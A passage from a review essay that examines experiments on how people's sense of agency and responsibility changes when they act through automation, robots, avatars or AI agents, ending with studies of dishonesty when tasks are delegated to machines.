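| Limerick and colleagues, second experiment | 13 | 300 ms | 94 ms | Saying "Go": −10 ms |

Tapping the arm produced more than twice as much binding as pressing the key, and 15 of the 18 people showed the difference. Didion and colleagues cite a later study that also found an advantage for skin. However, people who tap their arm feel it in both the finger and the arm, and touch seems to contribute to binding whether or not a person intended anything. Tapping the arm may therefore have given people a richer bodily experience without giving them more control over the tone.

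The evidence that voice commands reduce agency is weaker than the study's title suggests. Limerick and colleagues conclude that they did so in both experiments, but in the first, average binding was practically identical for speech and for the key. They reached their conclusion because binding differed reliably from zero for the key but not for speech, where individuals varied much more. That doesn't show that the two differed from each other, and they report no direct test of the difference.

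They also found a timing problem. The software counted the end of the word "Go" as the action, but participants placed the action about 316 ms earlier, near the start of the word. For them, the tone came roughly 800 ms after the action instead of the intended 500 ms. In the second experiment, the software counted from the start of the word and the tone came sooner. Average binding for the key and the spoken command then differed by about 104 ms in the expected direction, but this time binding for the key was not reliably different from zero either. Speaking may well weaken the feeling of agency, but these two experiments are too small to establish that.

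Limerick and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker sense of agency with speech commands. Talking uses working memory, which holds what people are currently thinking about, and other research links a heavier load on working memory with less agency. Speech also gives users less sensory feedback than a key, which they can see and touch. If the lack of feedback is the problem, a designer could add some, such as a vibration when the device accepts a command.

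But saying "Go" to produce a tone is very different from talking to an AI agent. People can easily give long, detailed instructions by speaking, and an operator who has said exactly which emails to delete may be more likely to judge that she caused the deletion, even if speaking gave her a weaker feeling of having caused it.

### Showing what the system will do next

Operators who have handed work over to an automated system might feel more in control if they know what it will do next. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two experiments in which people supervised an aircraft and received messages about what the system was about to do. The messages made people more willing to accept the system and improved performance.

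It is less clear that the messages restored agency. Le Goff and colleagues say they demonstrated benefits for acceptance and performance, and conclude more generally that the approach could help people keep a high sense of control. The ONERA review reports that the messages also increased the sense of control. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* offers some support for this, since extra information about the system's decision was associated with a stronger sense of agency, more confidence and better performance. Reducing the mental effort of the decision was also associated with a stronger sense of agency, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that taking work away from people always weakens it.

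If advance messages reliably increase the sense of agency, they could do so either by making an action predictable or by giving people control over it. Suppose an autopilot displays "turning left in three seconds". The message makes the turn predictable, but the operator can prevent it only if there is a cancel button. Binding might increase with or without the button, because predictable effects seem closer to what caused them. A designer who wants people to have good reason to take responsibility should care about the button, and an experiment would need to vary the message and the button separately to find out which one increases the sense of agency.

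Acceptance is also a doubtful sign of responsibility, because people who accept a system more readily may check it less. A message can help only someone who sees it. In the inbox case, the message "About to permanently delete 300 threads" would have been useless on its own because the operator had walked away.

### Giving orders to people

In most of these experiments, the participant either performed the last action or watched. A person using an AI agent instead gives an instruction, and the agent then takes an action that has a further effect. Psychologists first studied this arrangement with two people.

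Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Pfister and colleagues (2014) in which a leader pressed a button, which caused an outcome. A follower then had to press a second button as quickly as possible, which caused another outcome. The leader's time judgements showed binding for the follower's press, but not for the outcome of that press. At face value, this suggests that people who give orders feel agency over whether they are obeyed, but not over the consequences.

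But the follower showed no binding for the final outcome either, and delegation can't explain that, because the follower's own press caused the outcome. Perhaps binding was weak because the outcome came late in a chain of events, or because the follower was reacting to a signal and couldn't choose when to press. Either might also have affected the leader's result, so the experiment does not show that giving an order removed the leader's feeling.

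Caspar and colleagues (2018) more usefully compared people who acted themselves with people who ordered somebody else to act. According to the ONERA review, commanders had less sense of agency when they gave orders than when they acted, and the people who received the orders had less than when they chose freely. So the sense of agency that a commander loses does not simply pass to the subordinate, and there may be nobody who fully feels they produced the outcome.

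The evidence doesn't support the review's inference that giving an order "inevitably" reduces the sense of responsibility too. A manager may have no immediate feeling of having sent a letter her assistant posted, but still be certain that she is answerable for it.

### Giving orders to a computer

Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. They ran their first study online because of COVID-19 restrictions, and analysed the results of 35 people. In each trial, the participant pressed a key and heard a beep 200–700 ms later. After another 300–700 ms, a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and 200–700 ms after that, a square on the screen moved in that direction. Participants knew in advance which of the three gaps they would have to estimate.

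Participants gave a *specific* instruction by pressing an arrow key, and the voice announced that direction. They gave a *general* instruction by pressing the space bar, and the computer picked a direction at random.

Participants judged the gap between their press and the beep to be shorter than it was, which the researchers interpret as binding. The gap between the beep and the voice showed no clear effect, and participants overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement. Whether the instruction was specific or general made no detectable difference.

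The researchers were concerned that the computer responded to a beep rather than directly to the participant's key press, and that participants had no reason to care where the square went. For their second study, which included 47 people in the analysis, they removed the beep and turned the task into a game. The participant pressed a key, the voice said "left" or "right" 300–700 ms later, and a ghost-shaped character moved that way after another 200–600 ms, which won or lost the participant 10 points. Participants using an arrow key could send the character towards the points, and did so in 99% of trials, whereas those using the space bar won or lost by chance.

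The timing results were similar. After adjusting for gap length, participants' errors averaged −42 ms for the gap between their press and the computer's voice and +31 ms for the gap between the voice and the movement. Specific instructions again made no detectable difference.

The instructions made a large difference to people's judgements. After 18 trials, participants rated how far they felt they had caused the character to move, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). They mostly gave high ratings after specific instructions and low ratings after general ones. Ratings after general instructions were low whether the character had won or lost points, so a good result was not enough to make people think they had caused it. When participants chose the direction, they were much more likely to judge that the movement was their doing, even though they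 showed no sign of a stronger feeling.

### What the two studies can support

The claim about feeling depends partly on how Didion and colleagues analysed the estimates. People underestimate long gaps more than short ones, so the researchers fitted a line that predicted the error from the length of the gap, and analysed the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted errors. They tested whether the residuals for each gap differed from zero, and counted a value clearly below zero as binding and anything else as no binding.

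But fitting such a line makes the residuals average zero across the whole data set, so if one gap's residual is below zero, another's must be above it. Suppose participants judged the gap after their press as 150 ms too short and the gap before the movement as 80 ms too short. Both gaps would seem compressed, with an average error of −115 ms. With equal numbers of trials and gaps of similar length, however, the residuals would be about −35 ms and +35 ms, and the gap before the movement would look stretched. The studies therefore give good evidence that participants judged the two gaps differently, but they do not show that binding was absent for the final outcome. Didion and colleagues mention that the uncorrected errors in the first study gave a similar pattern, but the gaps could fall in a similar order even if both were compressed.

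The two gaps also differed in ways unrelated to delegation. One ran from the participant's own press to a sound, and the other from a sound to a movement on the screen. The sound was a spoken word, and in the speech experiments people judged a word to occur near its start. If participants here did the same and the software counted from the end of the word, the gap before the movement would seem too long for that reason alone. A control condition in which the computer spoke and moved the character without any instruction would have shown how people judge that gap when they did nothing to cause it.

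Participants also did not estimate the time from their own press to the final movement, which was 500–1,300 ms in the game. This interval between the operator's action and its result is the one most people would think of when asked whether they feel they caused the result.

The result for judgements is more reliable, but the label "specific" could mislead. The space bar produced a random direction, so participants who pressed it had no influence over whether they won or lost, and their low ratings were accurate. A vague instruction to a real agent rarely leaves the operator with so little influence. "Clear my inbox" leaves a lot open, but it makes deletions far more likely than "sort my inbox" would, and an operator could foresee this. The study shows that people take less credit or blame for a direction they could not choose, but not that they would do the same for a loosely worded request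 whose risks they could have predicted.

Pressing the space bar did cause the character to move. Participants who denied causing the movement seem to have taken the question to be about its direction, which was what mattered for points. An operator whose agent deleted a lease might reason in the same way that they told it to tidy up, but not to delete that file.

Didion and colleagues accept that they can't prove their results apply to personal agents or remote surgery, where instructions have more serious consequences. They also interpret the similarity to Pfister's results as support for the view that people respond to computers much as they respond to other people. But the two patterns could look alike simply because both experiments put the outcome at the end of a chain of events. Comparing human and computer partners in one experiment would help test that view.

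### Cadets with an AI adviser

In other systems, such as the weapon systems that worried Cummings, the computer advises and the person decides. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports an experiment in which military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to launch an attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. Only some trials posed a moral problem. The cadets completed one block without AI support, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

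In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions, and the indirect measure of agency rose. The cadets' explicit ratings of responsibility fell when they worked with either AI.

The indirect measure of agency changed with the difficulty of the decision, while the cadets' ratings changed with the presence of an AI. The results therefore don't show that the cadets felt more agency over the decisions they felt less responsible for. People may feel more agency when making a hard moral choice because they pay closer attention to it, whoever is advising them.

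The fall in responsibility is the closest these experiments come to a test of Cummings's moral buffer. The cadets kept the authority to attack, but their ratings fell even though the software only advised them. This happened with the conservative AI too, so the cadets can't just have been looking for an excuse for attacking. They may have been displacing responsibility onto the computer, or accurately reporting that it had influenced them. To tell the two apart, researchers could check whether ratings fell on trials where the cadet would have made the same choice without the AI. The experiments were also simulations, so nobody was hurt and nobody would have to answer for a bad decision.

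### From seconds to hours

In these experiments, the feeling of agency depended mostly on features close to the moment of acting. Binding changed with how much of the planning people did before they pressed the button, and with whether they tapped a key or their own skin. It may also change with strong assistance and with speech. Judgements of agency changed with the wider situation: whether people could choose the outcome, how well the task went, and whether a computer had advised them. What people are told can also change their judgements. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with a computer partner showed no binding, but reported agency when the experimenters told them they had caused the outcome.

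Designers probably affect the feeling when they add a vibration to a button, and the judgement when they let the operator choose what happens to each folder. The judgement seems the better target for accountability because it is closer to what a landlord or a court would ask about, and in the game it followed how much influence people really had. That also makes it harder to raise honestly without giving the operator some actual control.

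The findings about feeling are unlikely to carry over directly to a task that takes hours, because the longest delay in any of these experiments was 2.25 seconds. Nobody could detect a 50 ms shift in someone's estimate of how long an afternoon lasted, where the ordinary error might be several minutes. Wen and colleagues add that binding is a noisy measure that needs many trials and repeatedly interrupts what people are doing.

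Brain recordings don't require interrupting the task. Wen and colleagues describe studies in which one rhythm of brain activity weakened when people felt agency over continuous movements. However, the same rhythm also weakens when people pay attention or prepare to move, so it can't be treated as a measure of agency. It would be even less useful for an operator who is away from the computer.

Judgements of agency are more promising, because someone can ask an operator about an outcome at any time, but her answer is harder to predict. In the game, one key press led to one result a second later. An agent may make hundreds of choices in an hour, and even a careful instruction will cover only some of them. If a choice it didn't cover goes wrong, the operator might answer like someone who pressed the arrow key, because she set the task, or like someone who pressed the space bar, because she never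 chose that step. The wait might also lower her rating of agency. In laboratory studies, these ratings fall as the delay before the effect grows, even though, as Wen and colleagues point out, people can still clearly see that their action caused it. But those participants expected a quick response, so the finding may not apply to someone who expects an agent to work for an hour.

Driving comes closest to a sustained task. The ONERA review reports that people in a simulator had less sense of agency with assisted driving than with manual driving. It also cites a study in which drivers held the wheel and watched the road when the car reminded them to, but still failed to stop it hitting an obstacle. Keeping people's hands on the controls evidently doesn't guarantee that they will act when needed. Driving still differs from using a software agent, because the driver is in the car and supervises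 events as they happen. A better test would give people an hour-long task to delegate to a software agent, vary how precisely they can instruct it while keeping its mistakes the same, and ask how responsible they feel before and after they find out what went wrong.

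## Experiments with humanlike robots, AI personas and avatars

An operator might feel less responsible for the email agent's actions if it is the humanlike Sophie instead of plain Mail Cleaner, because the operator would have someone else to blame. But Sophie could also make the operator feel more responsible, by becoming an extension of the operator. Researchers have mostly tested these predictions with robots and with avatars, which are bodies that a person controls or sees as their own.

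### Working beside a robot with a face

Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, had 292 students collect parts in a mock depot. Each student read items aloud from a list, and a partner called Chip said which drawer to open. The student took the items out, and Chip carried the bins. Chip was a man in a third of the sessions, a robot with a face, hair, a denim shirt and a baseball cap in another third, and the same robot wearing a silver box instead in the rest. The robot seemed to work by itself, but the same man was steering it and speaking through it from the next room. The instructions also described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor, which made nine combinations with 32 or 33 students in each.

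The experimenter gave every pair the same scores, between 72% and 100%, so that everyone saw some success and some failure. Students then answered five questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including how far it was their job to perform well, how far they felt ownership of the task and how far the result was out of their hands. A higher average means that they felt more responsible:

| Chip's status | Man | Robot with a face | Silver robot |
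|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.65 | 4.62 | 5.24 |
| Peer | 4.85 | 4.68 | 4.92 |
| Supervisor | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| All | 4.81 | 4.64 | 5.02 |

Students felt more responsible beside the silver robot than beside the one with a face. The difference was modest (0.38 points, a little over a third of the typical spread between students) but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

The results for the man don't fit the idea that people hand over more responsibility to partners who seem more human, because students' ratings beside him fell between those for the two robots. Passers-by in a public plaza rated the human-likeness of the robot with a face at only 3.69 out of 7, against 2.90 for the silver version. The experiment may therefore show the effect of an obviously mechanical partner more than that of a humanlike one. Students seemed to talk more to the silver robot and ask it more questions,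 though neither difference was statistically reliable. People who think a partner needs everything explained may feel that more of the job depends on them.

The gap in felt responsibility between the two robots was widest when Chip was a subordinate, at 0.62 points, and was about a quarter of a point otherwise. Hinds and colleagues had predicted that people would feel most responsible with a machine-like subordinate, and ratings in that condition were reliably higher than in the other five robot conditions combined. That comparison does not prove that a robot's status changes the effect of its appearance, because the machine-like robot had higher ratings at every status. But an AI agent takes instructions from its operator, so the subordinate conditions resemble it most, and in those people felt more responsible with the machine-like robot.

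Students blamed the two robots about equally for mistakes (3.39 and 3.30 out of 7), although they gave the one with a face more credit. The experiment therefore found no evidence that a humanlike face makes people more likely to use a robot as a scapegoat. The robot's status had a larger effect on blame. Students blamed robot supervisors more (3.83) than robot peers or subordinates (3.07 and 3.13), but did not feel reliably less responsible themselves. Across the whole experiment, students who blamed Chip more felt only slightly less responsible (correlation −0.15), which counts against the assumption that a fixed amount of blame is divided between person and robot.

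The face did not detectably change what students did, either. They consulted the two robots about equally often when a part was missing or an instruction was unclear. Hinds and colleagues still recommend machine-like robots for work where personal responsibility matters, and humanlike ones where people need to feel less burdened. The ratings give that advice some support, but the experiment offers no evidence that the silver robot made anyone more careful.

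### Acting when a robot could have acted instead

In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), participants watched a balloon on a screen inflate towards a pin and could stop it by tapping a cube. They lost up to 60 points for stopping it early, as little as 1 for stopping it late, and 80 to 100 if it burst. They played some blocks of trials alone. In others, Cozmo, a small toy robot that doesn't look human, sat across the table with its own cube. If Cozmo stopped the balloon, the participant lost nothing.

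After each trial, participants saw how many points they had lost and rated from 1 to 8 how much control they felt over that outcome. The trials in which the participant stopped the balloon are the most informative, because a light confirmed who had acted. The second experiment replaced Cozmo with an air pump that sometimes broke down. The third used Cozmo again and added a separate session with a human partner, in which participants could see only the partner's hand.

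| Other possible cause | People analysed | Control rating without it | Control rating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cozmo | 30 | 6.50 | 6.23 |
| Faulty air pump | 30 | 5.82 | 5.72 |
| Cozmo or a person (average) | 26 | 6.58 | 6.28 |

Participants felt slightly less control when Cozmo could have acted but didn't. A human partner had a similar effect, while the pump had no reliable effect. Ciardo and colleagues explain this with a model from earlier work on human partners. In this model, people deciding when to tap also think about what the other player might do, which makes their own choice less fluent and weakens their sense of control. The pump wouldn't have this effect because it makes no decisions for people to think about.

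Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people felt less control because they credited the robot with intentions, but they did not measure whether participants did so. In the third experiment, participants rated how humanlike, lively and intelligent Cozmo seemed, and those ratings had no detectable relation to their sense of control. Unlike the pump, Cozmo also had points to lose and a place on the leaderboard, and participants heard that it was trying to improve its score. The researchers did not test whether the fall in sense of control was larger with Cozmo (0.27 points) than with the pump (0.10 points, in a different group of people).

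The most useful result for designers may be that the Cozmo robot, which doesn't look human, reduced people's sense of agency about as much as another person did. If people feel less control because something else might act, a plain agent called Mail Cleaner could reduce their sense of agency as much as one called Sophie.

The effect was small. When nobody acted and the balloon burst, the researchers detected no difference in control ratings between participants with and without a partner. Bursts made up only 7–14% of the trials with Cozmo or a person, so the study could have missed a small effect. But these trials most closely resemble the case of an operator who could have stopped a harmful deletion and didn't.

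### Feeling agency over what a robot does

More often, an operator watches an agent act or finds out later that it has. In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022) tested whether people feel vicarious agency over the actions of iCub, a humanoid robot with a face and hands. They analysed the results of 31 people, who used the clock method to report when a key was pressed. The participant pressed the key in some blocks and iCub pressed it in others. In half the blocks, a tone followed 250 ms later.

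Participants showed binding: they judged the press to have happened about 15 ms later on average when a tone followed. Roselli and colleagues conclude that participants felt about as much agency over iCub's presses as over their own, because the difference was not statistically significant. But the shifts estimated from their model were about 19 ms for participants' own presses and 11 ms for iCub's, and the difference only just missed significance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from almost zero to 17 ms, so the effect for iCub may be as large as for participants' own presses or much smaller.

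Roselli and colleagues think iCub's human shape helped people represent its movements as they would their own. The experiment can't show this, because it had no comparison in which something without a human shape pressed the key. As in Buehner's experiment with a button-pressing machine, participants may have linked iCub's press to the tone simply because they knew the press caused it.

*Intentions with actions* (Roselli and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study using the Cozmo robot, reported that people showed binding for tones that Cozmo caused by a physical action, but not for tones it caused digitally. A visible movement may therefore matter more than a humanlike body. An email agent makes no visible movement when it deletes a file, even if it has a portrait.

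Participants' beliefs about robots seemed to matter too. Those who credited robots with more intentions in a questionnaire before the iCub experiment also showed stronger binding for iCub's presses. This is compatible with Ciardo and colleagues' seemingly opposite conclusion, because people in the balloon game rated their own act when a robot could have acted instead, whereas here they judged the robot's act.

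Neither experiment changed what participants believed, however, and people who readily see intentions in machines may also watch them more closely. In *When performing actions with robots*, Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024) did vary how they presented a robot, and found that a sense of joint agency emerged when they presented it as an intentional agent. Framing may therefore help to create the feeling that "we" did something. It is unclear how much responsibility people with that feeling would accept for a bad result.

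### Moving with a human or a computer

*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) compared human and computer partners in a task where both partners controlled the same movement. Forty-six students worked in pairs, each holding a motorised arm that moved a cursor to one of two virtual buttons. Pressing a button caused a tone after 300, 500 or 700 ms, and the students estimated the delay.

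In some blocks, each student moved a cursor alone. In others, the two shared a cursor that stayed halfway between their positions, while the motors pulled their hands together. In the remaining blocks, a computer took the other student's place. It picked a button at random, never changed its choice, and pulled the student's hand to it slightly faster than people usually moved.

At the end, students rated how strongly they had felt they were pressing the button intentionally, from −3 to 3. The averages were 2.57 alone, 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the computer. Yet the time estimates from the 41 students included in that analysis showed no overall difference between the three conditions.

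The computer always led, so the low agency ratings people gave after working with it may reflect having their hand pulled to a button rather than having a computer as a partner. In most of the human pairs, one student also tended to lead, and leaders usually reported more agency and showed more binding than followers. To find out whether it matters that the partner is a computer, the researchers would need a computer that sometimes follows.

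Woolford and Suzuki also describe an earlier experiment in which people showed less binding with a computer partner than with a human one, even when they believed the computer was human. Their own experiment did not reproduce this difference. If the earlier result is right, how a partner moves can matter more than what people believe about it, and giving an agent a human name may do little for the immediate feeling of agency. The earlier result is hard to reconcile with the framing effect that Navare and colleagues found, unless direct physical contact gives people cues that override a description.

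### A game that everyone lost

In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), Kawai, Miyake and colleagues arranged for every participant to do badly and then asked who was responsible. Forty-eight people in Japan played a money game with a woman, a small talking robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, both players chose either "I want more" or "I will give it over to my partner". If only one asked for more, that player got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both asked for more, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither got anything. The researchers falsely told participants that earlier players had averaged 500 yen. The partner asked for more six times and gave way four times, in random order, which kept every participant below that figure.

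Participants then rated each side's responsibility for the disappointing total from 1 to 7:

| Partner | Participant's own responsibility | Partner's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 4.17 | 3.42 |
| Robot | 4.33 | 3.02 |
| Computer | 3.88 | 3.10 |

Neither rating differed reliably between partners. Answers varied widely from person to person, so the experiment could have missed a difference as small as the one between the two robots in the parts depot. On average, participants held themselves more responsible than they held any partner. Kawai and colleagues point out that Japanese people tend to attribute failures to themselves, so people elsewhere might divide responsibility differently.

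Participants' impressions of the robot did correlate with how they divided responsibility. They placed more responsibility on the robot, relative to themselves, if they thought it could feel (a correlation of 0.34), and less if they thought it could think and plan (−0.43). These correlations were not reliable for the woman or the computer. Kawai and colleagues suggest that a capable robot seemed unlikely to have caused the failure, while a robot with emotions seemed to have acted selfishly. If they are right, two humanlike qualities have opposite effects on blame, so Sophie's warmth might increase the blame she receives while her apparent competence might reduce it.

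This evidence is only suggestive. Participants rated the robot's mind after the game, so some may have decided that it was responsible and then described it as more emotional. The researchers also subtracted each person's own responsibility from the partner's before looking for correlations, which hides whether the participant's own share changed. (They also describe Hinds's experiment as showing that people blamed the humanlike robot more, but Hinds and colleagues found no such difference.)

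### Acting through an avatar

In the studies so far, the robot or computer has been a second party. With an avatar, the operator acts through the body herself, so the extension prediction is most likely to hold here. ISPR's *Illusion makes people speak with voice of their avatar* (2014) describes an experiment from Banakou and Slater's *Body ownership causes illusory self-attribution of speaking and influences subsequent real speaking* (2014), in which 44 people wore motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets. Participants saw a virtual body in place of their own, and it moved as they moved. Then it spoke, although they had said nothing. Participants felt that they had been speaking, and when they later did speak, the pitch of their voices shifted towards the avatar's.

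ICREA's *Was it me who was speaking?* explains that people normally attribute an act to themselves when they intended it, the result matches the intention and nothing else obviously explains it. The participants did not intend to speak, but the body seemed to be theirs and had matched their actions until then.

Banakou and Slater (2017), in *Embodiment in a virtual body that speaks produces agency over the speaking*, then removed participants' control over the avatar's movements. Thirty-six people felt touches on their hands and abdomen, either in or out of time with what they saw happen to the virtual body. Both groups reported a strong sense of owning the body and of agency over it, but their voices did not change afterwards. The researchers conclude that owning a body may be enough for the illusion of agency, while the change in voice probably depends on real control of the body's movements.

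Both groups reported the illusion, so well-timed touch can't explain it. Seeing the body from a first-person view and in a virtual mirror may be enough, or participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The change of pitch in the first experiment is harder to explain that way, since few people would guess that they were supposed to alter their voices. But accepting a stray remark as one's own is very different from accepting blame for an insult.

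Commercial avatars are more likely to give an operator a set of buttons than a whole virtual body. In *Impact of Human Control Levels in Avatar-Based Verbal Interaction on System Usability*, Brito and Lopes (2025) had 22 people serve customers in pre-recorded videos by clicking buttons that made an on-screen avatar speak. Some participants heard recordings of their own voice, and others heard a synthetic one. They had either one reply available or three to choose from, and the avatar spoke either immediately or after ten seconds.

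Hearing their own voice raised participants' agreement that the avatar's speech was "your own" by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, and having three replies to choose from raised it by 0.9. Only the choice of replies made the avatar's actions seem more consistent with participants' intentions. The delay had no reliable effect. Hearing their own voice may therefore make people feel that the words are theirs without making them feel that they intended them. An operator whose agent phoned a customer in her cloned voice might feel that she had spoken, even though she chose none of the words.

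The study is an undergraduate thesis, and some of its figures are inconsistent. For example, Brito and Lopes give the highest average agency score as both 30 and 37. They also seem to have analysed several answers from the same person as if they came from different people, which makes the effects look more certain than they are.

Other experiments changed the sense of agency without giving people more control. In *Positive narrativity enhances sense of agency toward a VR avatar* (2026), participants whose golem avatar had a flattering backstory found it more likeable and felt more agency over it than those whose golem had an unflattering one. In *Auditory Feedback for Enhanced Sense of Agency in Shared Control* (2022), Morita, Zhu and colleagues had people share control of a virtual robot gripper with an automated system. They added sounds meant to blur the line between the operator's movements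 and the machine's, and these limited the loss of agency at a medium level of automation.

A humanlike shape seems to matter less than whether a body responds to its operator. Roselli and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment in which participants saw either a virtual hand or a sphere in place of their own hand. Binding depended on whether the object moved with their hand, not on what it looked like.

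An agent can also influence its operator. In *Alignment of the attitude of teleoperators with that of a semi-autonomous android* (2022), people controlled part of an android's body while it spoke autonomously and expressed a preference for a painting. Their rankings of the paintings moved towards the android's choice more than those of people who were not operating it. An operator who comes to agree with what her agent said may be more willing to take responsibility for it, but only because the agent changed her mind, not because she controlled what it said.

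### AI copies of the user

A language model can also choose what an avatar says. *Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes ProxyMe, a virtual-reality prototype in which the user answers a question aloud and her avatar then speaks on her behalf. A program transcribes her answer, and a language model edits, extends or rewords it. The avatar delivers the new version, without her approving it first, in a clone of her voice or a neutral synthetic one.

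Evidence from other avatars suggests that the cloned voice and the ability to move the avatar's arms help the user feel that she is the one speaking. Seeing the avatar from outside rather than through its eyes probably weakens that feeling, as does waiting about 11.6 seconds for it to reply. Brito and Lopes found no reliable harm from a ten-second wait, but their participants had clicked on the line they were waiting to hear, so the finding may not apply here.

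Zhang and colleagues had planned but not yet run a user study when they described the prototype. They intended to compare the two voices in conversations about moral questions, with the avatar repeating the user's point, improving it or arguing for the opposite conclusion. Users would rate their own agency and authorship after each conversation.

The condition with the reversed conclusion should be the most revealing. A user might immediately say "It wasn't me!", or she might hear her own voice making the case and begin to doubt her own view. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people took a language model's output for their own beliefs, so the second reaction is plausible.

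For *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 people about AI clones that could chat with friends, write posts or turn down invitations on someone's behalf. Most of the clones were only ideas in a workbook, but six participants read conversations their friends had with a chatbot version of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that people tend to behave more like their clones to avoid awkward differences. As with the android, people may adapt to what an agent does in their name rather than reject it.

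Some avatars switch between a human operator and software that runs unsupervised. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that even partly operated avatars can make it unclear who should answer for what they do. The operator may also be unsure, because when she returns to a conversation that her avatar continued without her, she may struggle to remember which promises she made herself.

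None of these studies varied a language-model agent's name, voice or use of "I" while keeping its work the same, and measured how responsible its user felt. Even the planned ProxyMe study would vary the voice of the user's double, not of an assistant that works for the user. We can therefore still only infer how people would feel about Sophie and Mail Cleaner from studies of robots and avatars.

### Whose act, what result and which question

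The two predictions may hold for different acts. In the balloon game, people felt slightly less control over their own actions because a robot could have acted instead. With iCub and the speaking avatar, people seemed to feel some agency over things they had not done. The second effect matters more for an operator, because her agent does most of the acting. But the evidence for it comes from bodies that visibly move or that people see as their own, and an email agent with a friendly name has no such body.

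Results may also depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. The iCub study measured agency over a harmless tone. In the parts depot, the robot with a face gained credit but not blame. In the money game, which everyone lost, the kind of partner made no reliable difference to responsibility. People may be willing to share credit for success with a humanlike agent but judge failure by who could have prevented it. None of the experiments varied both the agent's appearance and whether it succeeded, so this explanation rests on comparing very different tasks.

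The studies also measured different things. Most measured control, ownership or timing, and only the parts depot and money game studies measured responsibility. The depot questions were largely about a duty to do the job well, which a student could feel before anything went wrong. In the money game, participants were asked who was responsible for a poor result. A machine-like partner could strengthen people's sense of duty without affecting whom they hold responsible when the result is poor.

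People's actual influence seems to matter more than the agent's appearance. In the depot, a face and clothes changed felt responsibility by 0.38 points. Having a choice of three replies instead of one made an avatar's speech feel more like the operator's own by 0.9 points, and losing control of the cursor to a computer had a far larger effect. The scales measure different things, so these effects can be compared only roughly. Still, giving operators a real choice would probably do more to make them feel responsible than removing Sophie's face.

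In most of the robot experiments, the robot was not working for the participant. Cozmo played for its own points, and participants in the money game heard that the robot's winnings would pay for its development. Only the subordinate version of Chip had a role like an agent's. Someone who sets an agent a goal and benefits from its work has reasons to feel responsible for what it does that a fellow player lacks, whatever the agent looks like.

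## Experiments on cheating and selfishness through a machine

In delegation experiments, participants give a machine a task and keep the money it earns. Many people stay honest in such experiments even when lying would pay and nobody would punish them, partly because cheating would make them think less of themselves. If delegating to a machine makes them feel less responsible for the result, they should cheat more or keep more money for themselves. Participants' own ratings of how responsible they feel might miss this effect, because people who have just cheated may give whatever answer makes them look best. But people may also cheat more for reasons unrelated to how responsible they feel.

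### Ten rolls of a die

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a game in which participants saw a die roll and reported the number. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same ten rolls: 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3. An honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported a 6 every time earned the maximum of 60.

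In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a simple program report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways.

Some participants wrote explicit rules for what the program should report for each of the six numbers. Someone who wanted it to report every 1 as a 6 had to write that as a rule, and would earn 45 cents because two of the rolls were 1s.

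Others chose the program's training data from three sets of example reports. The reports matched the rolls in the first set, were sometimes too high in the second, and were always 6 in the third.

The last group set a goal on a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program turned the chosen position into a target total between 35 and 60, then changed rolls at random until they added up to that total. If the positions were evenly spaced, each step was worth about four cents. These participants never had to tell the program to falsify anything.

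A second study, with 801 people, was the same except that participants with access to the program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. The results were nearly identical among those who used it:

| How participants reported | Honest participants in both studies (approximate) |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | 75% |
| Through a choice of training data | 50% |
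| Through a goal on a dial | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest on the dial only if they chose "maximize accuracy". Someone who moved it one step, perhaps thinking that a little weight on profit was reasonable, counted as a partial cheat. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent. The strict definition may exaggerate how dishonest people were, but it doesn't account for the main findings, which held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

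In the second study, Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague, but about half did so whichever interface they had. Those who chose to delegate were also no less honest than the people in the first study who had to. It therefore seems more likely that people with no particular plan to cheat did so once the interface made it easy than that they sought out the machine as cover for cheating.

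### Deniability or permission

Köbis and colleagues explain the results by *plausible deniability*. Cheating makes people uncomfortable because they see themselves as dishonest or others see them that way. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" feels this discomfort in full, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the same money without asking for a lie. They link this to Bandura's moral disengagement.

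Participants probably knew what they were asking for. When the researchers showed the training data to a separate group, the most common prediction of what the program would do was correct for each set. With the vaguer interfaces, though, participants didn't have to spell out the lie. Commercial software can also make this unnecessary. Köbis and colleagues mention a review-writing tool that turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims until regulators stepped in.

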